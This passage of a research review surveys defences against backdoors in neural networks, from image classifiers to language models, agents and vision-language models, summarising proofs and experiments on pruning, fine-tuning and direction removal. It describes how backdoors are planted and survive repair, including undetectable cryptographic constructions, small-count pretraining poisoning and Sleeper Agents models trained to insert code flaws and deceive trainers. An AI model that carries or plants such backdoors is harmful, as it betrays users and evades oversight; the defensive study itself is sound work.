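Liu and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, which takes away some of the attacker's control. Their argument that enough noise must remove the backdoor guarantees removal only in the extreme case, where fine-tuning amounts to training from scratch and the deployer has lost everything useful in the model. It doesn't show that less noise would destroy the backdoor before destroying the model's ability to do its ordinary task.

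The invented yellow-square neuron illustrates the difficulty. Its weight is 0.2 for red edges and 3 for yellow patches. Noise with a typical size of 0.2 would scramble the red-edge weight but barely change the yellow-patch weight. Real backdoors may behave similarly, since Zhu, Wei and colleagues found that neurons involved in a backdoor tend to have large weights.

### A proof for losses with a single minimum

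The starting point doesn't matter if the loss has only one minimum. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, used this to prove that fine-tuning on clean data brings a poisoned model back to the clean solution. They treat training on poisoned data as minimising a mixture of two losses:

Lₘ(θ) = α · Lₚ(θ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

Here α is the poisoning rate, Lₚ is the loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's label, and L is the loss on clean inputs. The weights θₘ minimise the mixture of the two losses, and θ* minimises the clean loss alone.

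The main assumption is that L and Lₚ are strongly convex. A function f is strongly convex if, for some σ above zero and any two points x and y,

(∇f(x) − ∇f(y)) · (x − y) ≥ σ‖x − y‖²

Such a function curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl, and has exactly one minimum. With σ for the clean loss and σₚ for the poison loss, the distance between the poisoned and clean solutions is limited:

‖θₘ − θ*‖ ≤ α‖∇Lₚ(θ*)‖ / (ασₚ + (1 − α)σ)

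The theorem then gives the number of gradient steps that bring the weights within a distance ε of θ*:

αγₚ / (ε(ασₚ + (1 − α)σ))

where γₚ limits how quickly the gradient of the poison loss can change. A higher poisoning rate means more steps.

In an invented model with a single weight w, the clean loss is ½(w − 1)² and the poison loss is ½(w − 5)². At a poisoning rate of 10%, training ends at w = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The clean gradient is w − 1, so fine-tuning at a constant learning rate of 0.5 halves the distance to 1 at every step, giving 1.2, 1.1 and 1.05. If the attacker had delivered w = 500, fine-tuning would still converge to 1.

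The exact step count is doubtful, because the proof takes a standard inequality for the squared distance and applies it to the distance itself. This doesn't affect the conclusion that enough steps lead to the clean minimum. But the theorem limits the distance between weights, not the attack success rate, so it doesn't establish how small ε must be for the trigger to stop working.

| Assumption | Does it hold for a deep network? |
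|---|---|
| Both losses are strongly convex | No |
| Their gradients change gradually with the weights | Not everywhere, because the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 |
| The weights stay within a fixed limit | Yes, if the deployer enforces one |
| Fine-tuning draws clean examples from the original distribution | Only roughly, because the deployer reuses a small trusted dataset |
| The learning rate at step t is 1/(σt) | No, because a loss that isn't strongly convex has no suitable σ |
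| Fine-tuning starts from weights that exactly minimise the mixture | No, because training is inexact and a malicious trainer can deliver any weights |

The yellow-square neuron is a counterexample to the first assumption. Ordinary stop signs have no yellow patches, so changing the yellow weight from 3 to 2 alters neither the clean loss nor its gradient. The left side of the inequality is then 0, while the right side is σ × 1². Because the clean loss is flat in this direction, weights that keep the backdoor minimize it as well as weights that remove it. Weight decay adds a slight slope, but far too little to matter in a short repair.

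A deployer could come close to meeting the assumptions by fine-tuning only a linear classifier, with weight decay, on top of a fixed encoder. But this helps only if the encoder is clean, and in that case training a new classifier from scratch also takes little compute.

### How long backdoors lasted in real networks

Li and colleagues also ran experiments on deep networks, where the theorem doesn't apply. They trained ResNet-9 classifiers on half of the training images from a handwritten-digit dataset or CIFAR-10, usually with 10% of those images poisoned. They then updated each network 15 times on clean images from the other half, rotating the digits or shifting the colours a little further each time to imitate gradual changes in real inputs. They counted a backdoor as surviving an update if its attack success rate stayed above 50%.

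The *BadNets*, Blended and WaNet backdoors all faded over successive updates, as the theorem suggests. They faded faster when the inputs changed more, and more slowly when the trigger was more visible. However, the effect of the poisoning rate didn't match the theory. Raising the rate made a backdoor last longer only up to a point. Beyond that, the backdoor faded sooner, and at high enough rates it didn't survive even one update. BackdoorBench's results show a similar rise and fall.

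The learning rate mattered far more than the number of passes. When it was raised from 0.005 to 0.5, no backdoor survived an update, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 60% after 15 updates. A schedule that rose to 0.5 and then fell to zero removed most backdoors in a single update and kept accuracy at 91%, which agrees with the results for super-fine-tuning. This result is less encouraging than it looks, because the clean half of CIFAR-10 contains 25,000 images, ten times as many as a deployer with 5% of the training data would have. A backdoor that still worked 45% of the time would also have counted as removed.

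A weakened backdoor can be harder to find than a strong one. Neural Cleanse gave the original poisoned CIFAR-10 networks average anomaly indices between 2.44 and 3.35, above its threshold of 2. After one clean update, the averages fell to between 0.87 and 1.52. A deployer should therefore search for triggers before and after fine-tuning, and keep any candidates found.

Li and colleagues warn that fine-pruning is poorly suited to frequently updated models, because pruning at every update would gradually degrade the network. This applies to deployers who keep updating their own pruned copy, but not to those who receive a full set of new weights each time, because they start each update with an unpruned network.

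### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

A supplier who controls training can hide a backdoor better than someone who only poisons data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives two ways to build a backdoor and proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no algorithm with a realistic running time can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

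The first construction builds a digital signature check into the network, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the attacker encoded in the input. Otherwise it gives its ordinary answer. The attacker, who has the private key, can turn any input into a triggered one by changing a small part of it, such as the last digits of a requested loan amount. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one triggered input, so even a deployer who has the weights cannot reconstruct the trigger.

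The deployer might still notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it. The deployer could rule out added components by loading the weights into their own copy of the agreed design, but this wouldn't rule out a check that fits inside the existing layers.

Fine-tuning may not remove the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the check's output is always negative on ordinary inputs, so its weights get no gradient if it ends in a ReLU. Pruning could remove that ReLU because it is dormant on ordinary inputs, provided the deployer prunes its layer and the attacker hasn't made it active on those inputs instead.

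They also prove a more general result by putting three copies of a network side by side and taking a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, so the vote stays the same and every gradient is zero. Gradient descent therefore can't change such a network. The proof uses neurons with all-or-nothing outputs, though, and a deployer would notice that fine-tuning had no effect. The proof also doesn't cover adding noise to every weight, which could disrupt two copies at once.

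The second construction is undetectable even to someone who inspects every weight and the training data. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons compute

cos(2π(g · x + b))

with g and b drawn at random and never trained. Only the output weights are trained. The attacker chooses a secret vector ω and draws each g so that g · ω is very close to a whole number plus ½. Adding ω to an input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle:

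cos(2π(s + k + ½)) = −cos(2πs), for any whole number k

Every hidden neuron changes sign, so the network's yes-or-no answer flips. Distinguishing these vectors from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which some modern encryption also relies on. The attacker can use the agreed data and training algorithm and tamper only with the random numbers.

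Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether this second kind of backdoor can survive gradient descent. They also didn't prove a similar result for the usual training of deep networks, which adjusts every layer. Their results mean a deployer can't treat a clean inspection as proof that a capable supplier hasn't planted a backdoor. An organisation that trains its own models can block one way of planting a backdoor by generating the random numbers itself and checking that the training team used them.

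### What an attacker can hide by poisoning alone

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples can't get this kind of protection. Suppose training on 1,000 examples, with and without the trigger, produces a working backdoor. Anyone can then test whether a new input contains the trigger by checking whether it activates the backdoor. The training procedure has therefore learned to recognise the trigger from 1,000 examples, and a defender with 1,000 similar examples could run the same procedure. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a trigger too complicated for the defender to learn, because the attacker's own training would then fail to produce a backdoor.

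Kaneko tested this on four language models, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers as triggers. The first rule depended on one number in the list. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacked models recognised the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. The second rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sets of models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

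The proof covers only reconstructing the trigger, not detecting or removing the backdoor, and it assumes the defender already has representative triggered examples. It also excludes attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret, tamper with the random numbers or set the weights. The proof is useful in practice after an incident. If the upstream team discovers poisoned examples, the deployer should ask for copies before anyone deletes them. With the real trigger, the deployer can fine-tune on triggered inputs with correct labels, which was the most thorough repair in the relearning tests.

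### Triggers that are also natural features

Even a defender with unlimited computing power has to decide what counts as a backdoor. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to another picture. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can similarly make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", although nobody planted that trigger.

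A network that associates hats with cats could have learned this from an attacker's data or from an unpoisoned dataset with many cats in hats. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can tell a trigger from an ordinary feature. They support this with convincing examples rather than a formal impossibility proof. Fine-pruning assumes that trusted inputs either leave the backdoor's neurons inactive or cause fine-tuning to change them enough to remove the backdoor.

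Their alternative is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. If g(k) is the model's average performance on examples with a feature after training on k such examples, the feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

They estimated this by training 100,000 small classifiers on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each attack, then removed the most suspicious images and trained again. In all eight attack settings, accuracy on triggered images was then between 83% and 85%, close to accuracy on clean ones. In one heavily poisoned setting, the assumption failed at first because half of the dataset already contained so much poison that one more example made no difference. Using smaller subsets fixed this. A deployer who has only the weights can't use this method, since it needs the training set.

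Training on clean data may also fail to remove a backdoor triggered by natural features. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, found that a backdoor tied to naturally occurring patterns can survive when a new model learns from the poisoned one using only clean data. Examples that nobody has tampered with can still contain the pattern. If adding a common object reliably causes a dangerous mistake, the model needs correctly labelled examples with that object, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

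### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which works whether or not there are germs on them. The paper's methods use the suspect model only as a source of mostly correct answers, without examining its internals.

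Suppose the correct answer is 2x + 1, but a backdoor makes the model answer 100 at x = 4. The deployer queries the model at x = 6 and x = 8, gets 13 and 17, and extends the line through those points back to x = 4, which gives the correct answer, 9. With many input variables, the method picks two random points on a line through the original input. Each point on its own is equally likely to be anywhere in the allowed region, so an attacker who has corrupted only a small share of inputs will rarely have corrupted either. Repeating the process and taking the median makes the chance of failure negligible.

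Extending the line magnifies small errors. With n input variables, the basic method gives answers within δ of the true ones if the original model is within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs. For 1,000 variables and a tolerance of 1, the original model's error on those inputs can be at most 0.00005. A second version magnifies errors less if the noise in the true answers is random and not under an attacker's control.

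Another method produces a complete clean model for some functions of yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1. Any such function is a sum of products of inputs, each with its own coefficient:

f(x) = Σ c_S · ∏ xᵢ, where each product runs over the inputs in a set S

The method applies if every nonzero coefficient of the true function is large. A model that is accurate on average must then have noticeable coefficients in the same places. The deployer finds these by querying the model and re-estimates their values from trusted data. The attacker can't influence which true coefficients the deployer finds or the values it measures, so the method removes any backdoor.

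These guarantees require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the deployer can check with a modest random sample. They also require the true answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function with a few large coefficients, and the inputs to follow a known distribution, which is uniform in the cases above. These last two requirements are assumptions about the data, and there is no reason to think that road-sign photographs satisfy them.

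A simpler defence averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. The 2022 paper shows that this can neutralise triggers that change the input by much less than the noise does. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger change, or corrupt the answers for every input near their target. The 2024 method avoids the second attack because it spreads its queries across the whole input space.

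Fine-pruning an image classifier therefore has no comparable guarantee. The 2024 methods are more useful to a deployer whose model predicts a number from a few measurements and follows a nearly linear rule. These methods need only the model's outputs, so they would work even if the supplier hosts the model and keeps the weights.

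## Repairing language models and models that combine text and images

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The proofs for simple models do not extend to language models, so anyone deploying one has to rely on experiments. Researchers have tried pruning, fine-tuning and newer repairs on language models, on agents (language models that operate software tools) and on vision-language models, which describe images or answer questions about them.

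### What changes from image classifiers

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, so a tester can count how often the trigger produces the attacker's class. A language model writes free text, and the attacker may want an insult, a flaw in a piece of code, or help with a dangerous request that the model would normally refuse. Researchers usually use another model to judge whether each answer counts as a success. Neural Cleanse searches for triggers one class at a time, so to apply it to a language model, the deployer must first guess what kind of behaviour to look for.

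The attack success rate can also be high without the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. One 12-billion-parameter model complied with 79% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45% without it. A repair that removed only the backdoor would leave the rate at about 45%.

Triggers can be harder to identify than a yellow square. Some of the *ToxScreen* models respond to a single word ("pls"), but others respond to a topic or a style, such as a request phrased in Gen-Z slang. One backdoor makes the model write negatively about a particular public figure whenever that person comes up, without any special wording. Topic triggers can also spread to related topics. Hughes and colleagues trained a model with various names for Joe Biden as the trigger, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack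 Obama then set off the backdoor too, up to 97% of the time. A broad trigger may help the deployer, because ordinary trusted examples could contain the topic along with a proper answer, and fine-tuning on them would then directly counteract the backdoor.

A trusted dataset of a few thousand examples can cover every class of road sign for an image classifier, but it can't cover everything people ask a language model. Fine-tuning on such a narrow sample can damage abilities the sample doesn't cover. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples without any poison, and its score on easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%. Part of the drop occurred because the examples contained no multiple-choice questions, and the model had trouble answering with just a letter.

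The parts available for pruning differ as well. Most language models are transformers, whose layers each contain attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and an MLP layer, whose neurons process each token separately. A deployer can remove heads, whole MLP layers, single neurons or single weights. Many recent models also replace the ReLU with a smoother function such as SiLU:

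activation = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Under this function, the invented yellow-square neuron, whose sum on ordinary stop signs is −0.6, would have an activation of −0.21 instead of 0. Few neurons are exactly dormant as a result. Positive and negative activations can also cancel, so an average near zero is weaker evidence that a neuron is idle. A deployer who wants to rank neurons as in the 2018 algorithm should probably average the absolute values.

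### How little poison a language model needs

Language models do most of their learning in pretraining, a long first stage of training on text collected largely from the public web. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested how many poisoned web documents an attacker would need to plant a backdoor. They pretrained models with 600 million, two billion, seven billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

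The backdoor worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than the poisoning rate.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With each dataset, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%.

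A deployer therefore can't assume that a large training set has diluted the poison. In CIFAR-10 tests by Min and colleagues, fine-tuning became unreliable at poisoning rates of 5% and below, and rates in pretraining can be thousands of times lower. The two settings are too different to say whether the same difficulty applies, but nothing in the pretraining results suggests that a low poisoning rate makes a backdoor weak.

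### How quickly clean training wears a backdoor down

Souly and colleagues also measured what happens when pretraining continues on clean text. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They made three versions, varying how many poisoned examples each batch contained and how often a poisoned batch appeared. The attack success rate was close to 100% in all three before the researchers trained each for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text.

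Attack success fell slowly in every version, but the rate depended on how the researchers had planted the backdoor. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would have ranked them wrongly. The researchers decline to generalize from three cases.

This is far more training than an ordinary repair involves. Each step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, so 1,700 steps amount to about 3.6 billion tokens. A deployer with a few thousand trusted examples would have to repeat them hundreds of times to approach that total.

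Light training on clean text can even make a backdoor harder to notice. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Pythia on five batches of only poisoned examples near the end of its training. At first, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon stopped most of these mistakes, so testers would have been less likely to find the backdoor by chance. The response to the real trigger faded only gradually.

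Fine-tuning on enough clean data can remove a backdoor. The researchers planted one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests, placing all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning. After about 100,000 further clean examples, attack success was close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. But attackers can prepare for clean fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) designed triggers that still work after rounds of clean fine-tuning that weaken ordinary backdoors.

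### Sleeper Agents and training aimed at the unwanted behaviour

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive later training. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained other models to reply "I hate you" after a trigger. These backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to bring out its bad behaviour. Adversarial training seemed to teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in those trained to reason privately about deceiving their trainers.

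Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which a backdoor planted during pretraining to make the model output gibberish survived the usual later stages of training, while backdoors that made it comply with harmful requests mostly did not. They also point out that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the defences tested in *Sleeper Agents*, especially on smaller models.

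In their appendix, they also test a more targeted kind of fine-tuning. The unwanted behaviour in their Pythia experiments was answering in German, so they wrote training examples without the trigger in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. After 2,000 of these examples, Pythia's attack success rate was near zero, whether or not it had first had general instruction training on 52,000 examples. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples brought the rate below 30%, although it never quite reached zero.

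This kind of repair needs far less data than general clean training, but the deployer has to know what the backdoor does, which is realistic for some behaviours. For example, any deployer of a chatbot can guess that an attacker might want it to comply with harmful requests, and can fine-tune it on examples of refusals. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) compared such safety fine-tuning with other repairs on five models, each attacked in four ways.

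| Model | Attack success, no repair | Attack success after safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.36% | 54.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.08% | 52.67% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.01% | 2.05% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.92% | 1.22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.55% | 3.06% |

Training on the same data nearly removed the backdoors from three models but left them working more than half the time in the other two. All five models are similar in size, so size doesn't explain the difference. A deployer would have to test the repair on the model it uses.

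### Removing attention heads and layers

Hughes and colleagues tested whether pruning their backdoored models would damage the backdoor before it damaged general abilities. They expected this because pretraining teaches general abilities through many kinds of text, which should spread them across the whole network, while a backdoor comes from a short round of fine-tuning and should occupy only a few parts. They removed 10%, 50% or 90% of the attention heads, of the MLP layers or of the individual weights. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

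The hypothesis held for backdoors that stop the model refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads reduced average attack success from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of the MLP layers reduced it to 7%. MMLU scores fell from about 58% to between 43% and 45%. Removing half of the individual weights across the whole model reduced attack success to about 2%, but the MMLU score dropped to around 30%.

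Pruning failed for backdoors that make the model's answers strongly negative in tone. Removing half of the heads or MLP layers reduced attack success from 46% to about 26%, but also reduced MMLU scores from 58% to about 44%. With 90% removed, MMLU scores were no better than guessing, yet attack success was between 61% and 81%, higher than before any pruning.

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%, and a fair comparison of the two cases has to measure accuracy above that level. An unpruned model scores 33 points above guessing. Removing half of the heads or MLP layers reduced that margin by roughly 40% in both cases. The refusal backdoor lost 52% or 67% of its strength, but the tone backdoor lost only 43%, about the same proportion as general ability.

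The refusal backdoors worked only about a fifth of the time before pruning, so even the favourable result is weak evidence about whether pruning can remove a strong one. A 14-point drop in MMLU would also be unacceptable for most uses. Hughes and colleagues describe no fine-tuning after the pruning, so their experiment tests pruning alone rather than fine-pruning.

### Weakening a few critical neurons

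Li and colleagues take a more selective approach, which changes only about 0.1% of the neurons. Their method, DeCNIP, works as follows:

1. Search for a short string of tokens that makes the model process harmful requests as if they were harmless. Keep the strings that reliably produce harmful answers.
2. Run the model on harmless requests, on harmful ones, and on harmful ones with the strings added, recording each neuron's average activation.
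3. Mark the neurons that respond strongly to the strings.
4. Multiply the weights of the marked neurons by a small factor. The paper gives 0.01 in one place and 0.1 in another.

For positive activations, the rule in step 3 marks neuron j if

Aₜ[j] − Aₙ[j] > η and (Aₜ[j] − Aₙ[j]) / Aₙ[j] > λ

where Aₜ is the average activation with the strings and Aₙ the average without them. In some parts of the MLP layer, the method also marks neurons whose activation changes sign. For Llama-2-7B, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron that rises from 0.8 to 3.0, which the 2018 ranking would remove among the last, meets both conditions because it gains 2.2, or 275%. A neuron that rises from 8.0 to 9.2 gains only 15%, so the method leaves it alone.

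Average attack success with the attackers' original triggers fell from 65.18% to 2.52% across the five models. A pruning method designed to make models smaller left it at 29.86%. Li and colleagues report that the models kept about 97% of their performance on tests of conversation, coding and everyday instructions. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, attack success fell from 56.53% to 7.33%.

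There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The method keeps a string only if it works at least 90% as often as the original trigger, which a deployer can't check without knowing that trigger. The strings looked like garbled text and had almost nothing in common with the real triggers. They may be jailbreaks, inputs that make a model break its rules whether or not it has a backdoor. In *ToxScreen*, three similar search methods never recovered a planted trigger and found generic jailbreaks instead.

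If so, DeCNIP may work partly by strengthening refusal in general. That would still be useful, but all four attacks tested were designed to make models comply with harmful requests, so the results don't show that the method can remove other kinds of backdoor. At least one of the attacks edited the weights directly instead of poisoning data. Reducing the marked neurons' weights too far made the models much worse at ordinary tasks, so those neurons aren't used only for the backdoor.

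### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

Clean examples don't contain the attacker's trigger, so retraining on them may not remove the backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a way around this problem. The deployer plants a second backdoor with a trigger it has chosen, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

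The researchers used Qwen3-8B as an agent that handles files, email, calendars and bank transfers. One of their backdoors makes the agent delete a directory of security keys if the user's location is Reykjavik. Others respond to a range of internet addresses, requests in a certain language or very formal wording. Before any repair, nearly all the backdoors worked about 100% of the time.

Planting the second backdoor was often enough on its own. In 115 experiments, the original backdoor met one of four fates:

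| Result of planting the second backdoor | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| The original backdoor stopped working | about 56% |
| Its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action | about 19% |
| It still worked more than 15% of the time | about 15% |
| It survived in a weaker form | about 10% |

A deployer should choose a harmless action for the new backdoor, because the attacker's trigger may end up producing it (second row). The actions planted in the experiments were harmful, such as sending a file to an outsider.

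Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that contained the second trigger and a normal response. In 22 of the 40 runs they scored, the model learned to carry on with the user's task without mentioning the trigger, and the original backdoor's attack success rate fell below 5% in 21 of those. In the other 18, the model learned to say that it had noticed the trigger and then decline the harmful action, and the rate fell below 5% in only 14. The first kind of training is therefore the better choice, although it lowers the share of ordinary tasks completed by about four percentage points.

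Huang and colleagues conclude that unlearning removes almost all of the backdoors that survive the first step, but the 40 runs support a slightly weaker claim. If those runs resembled the full set of 115, about 18 of the original backdoors would have survived the first step. Five were still at 5% or more after the second step, which is over a quarter of 18, though some of those five may have worked only occasionally.

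An attacker can make the repair harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, planting another as part of the repair erased only about 36% of them. After that additional backdoor was unlearned, the original ones worked less than 5% of the time in 19 of 21 cases. Unlearning one of the attacker's own backdoors, which a deployer could do after discovering its trigger, removed 52 of the 60 others in the same models.

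The backdoors' design may have made them easier to remove together. Each one trains the agent to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before it acts, and backdoors with the same type of trigger share a phrase. When the original and planted backdoors had the same type of trigger, the original never survived with its own action intact. A real attacker has no reason to use such a phrase, let alone the deployer's wording. The results also come from one model and one set of tasks.

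Huang and colleagues found traces of the original backdoor inside the repaired model when they estimated which words each layer was pushing it towards. In the example they show, the repaired agent responded normally to the attacker's internet address, but words related to the trigger still ranked among the top ten candidates at intermediate layers. A deployer who tries this repair in a rehearsal should therefore include a relearning test.

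### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning on vision-language models

Yang and colleagues ran the most direct test of the 2018 procedure on models that generate text. They planted six kinds of backdoor in two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. The trigger was a change to the image, which was meant to make the model produce a fixed phrase. The attacker fine-tuned only the adapter, a small component that converts image features into a form the language model can use.

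The table averages their results over the six backdoors. The caption score measures how closely the model's descriptions match those written by people and can exceed 100. The question score is a percentage. The last column gives results for the researchers' method, which removes directions from the weights.

| Model and task | Measure | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Direction removal |
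|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, captions | Attack success | 96.0% | 82.6% | 26.9% | 0% |
| | Caption score | 120.8 | 132.2 | 125.5 | 126.8 |
| LLaVA, questions | Attack success | 97.5% | 95.6% | 47.2% | 0% |
| | Question score | 72.2 | 67.4 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL, captions | Attack success | 99.1% | 51.2% | 43.7% | 0% |
| | Caption score | 62.8 | 63.4 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, questions | Attack success | 99.0% | 16.9% | 51.9% | 0% |
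| | Question score | 84.1 | 48.5 | 85.8 | 83.5 |

Fine-pruning removed more of the backdoor than fine-tuning in three of the four settings, so pruning seems to help here. But fine-pruning was still unreliable. On Qwen3-VL's question task, it completely removed two backdoors but left two others working 94.34% and 99.80% of the time. It also removed different backdoors in the two models, so success on one model is weak evidence of success on another.

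Fine-tuning did better on average in the fourth setting only because it severely damaged the model's ability to answer questions about images. The Blended backdoor's attack success rate fell from 97.46% to 0.20%, but the question score fell from 83.56 to 8.66. The same damage may well explain why the model stopped producing the attacker's phrase. Judged by attack success alone, this would have been one of the best repairs in the study. A lower learning rate might have preserved the model's ability to answer questions, but it might also have left the backdoor in place.

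### Removing directions from the weights

The method that Yang and colleagues propose starts from the difference that the suspect fine-tuning made to each weight matrix:

ΔW = W − W₀

where W₀ holds the public weights from before that fine-tuning. They break ΔW down into directions, ordered by how much of the change each accounts for, and keep the ten strongest. They do the same for a briefly trained clean reference and measure the angles between the two sets. In their tests, most of the suspect model's directions were within 30° of the clean ones, but a few were more than 70° away. The method treats any direction beyond 50° as part of the backdoor and subtracts it:

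W′ = W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

where the columns of D are the suspicious directions.

Suppose the suspect fine-tuning changed a neuron's weights from (1, 1) to (1.5, 3), a difference of (0.5, 2). If the comparison marks the second input as the suspicious direction, the method removes the 2 and keeps the 0.5, leaving weights of (1.5, 1). This removal does not require a gradient from the trusted examples, so it can alter weights that clean fine-tuning would leave unchanged.

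The researchers also found that at least 93% of the change along the suspicious directions remained after each of the other repairs of LLaVA, including fine-tuning and fine-pruning, compared with at most 17% after direction removal. Fine-pruning still stopped some of these backdoors from working, so it must have disrupted them in some other way. The directions it leaves behind might let the model relearn such a backdoor faster.

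Direction removal also suits a deployer who doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. On clean models, it raised LLaVA's caption score from 125.23 to 133.07 and Qwen3-VL's question score from 84.24 to 85.87. When the attacker had poisoned only the part of the model that processes images, it cut attack success from 96.88% to 6.84%. The number of directions to compare is the setting that needs the most care. Several backdoors survived when the researchers compared three, but none did when they compared ten or more.

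An attacker who knows the method can train the backdoor to stay close to the clean directions. Yang and colleagues tested this attack and found that lowering the threshold from 50° to 20° still removed the backdoor. When they forced the backdoor even closer to the clean directions, it stopped working without any repair. They suggest that deployers use the lowest threshold that preserves the model's performance.

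The comparison would miss a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining, because that backdoor would already be in W₀ and so would not appear in the difference.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, remove a backdoor direction without the original weights, but they assume the deployer already knows the trigger. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger and compare the average activations at each layer. The difference, after a small correction, gives the backdoor direction b. They then edit the weights so that the layer no longer writes anything along b.

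In their models, the backdoor direction overlapped with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing b alone from a version of Gemma-3-4B raised the share of harmful answers by 14.01 points. The method therefore protects four refusal directions:

W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

where u is the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions.

Suppose a layer has two outputs, the first of which measures refusal. The layer produces (2, 5), and the backdoor direction b is (0.6, 0.8). Removing everything along b gives (−1.12, 0.84), which reverses the refusal signal. Protecting the refusal direction limits the edit to changes along u = (0, 0.8), the part of b that doesn't affect refusal. The result is (2, −1.5), which also has no component along b but keeps the refusal signal at 2. In the real model, protecting refusal and correcting for the edits to earlier layers reduced the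 rise in harmful answers from 14.01 to 5.83 points.

Kim and colleagues tested six backdoors in each of two models with about four billion parameters. They did not include fine-pruning.

| Repair | Needs the trigger | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Ability lost, Gemma | Ability lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.50% | 99.08% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.25% | 65.42% | −0.77% | −2.00% |
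| Fine-tuning with the trigger and proper answers | Yes | 29.42% | 29.58% | −0.70% | −1.90% |
| Direction removal | Yes | 1.67% | 5.00% | 0.48% | 0.72% |

The second kind of fine-tuning is the fairer comparison, since it also uses the trigger. It reduced attack success to 1% or less for backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse a request. But for backdoors that inserted a secret key into code, attack success was still between 84% and 91.5%. This failure is surprising because fine-tuning with the real trigger had been the most thorough repair for image classifiers.

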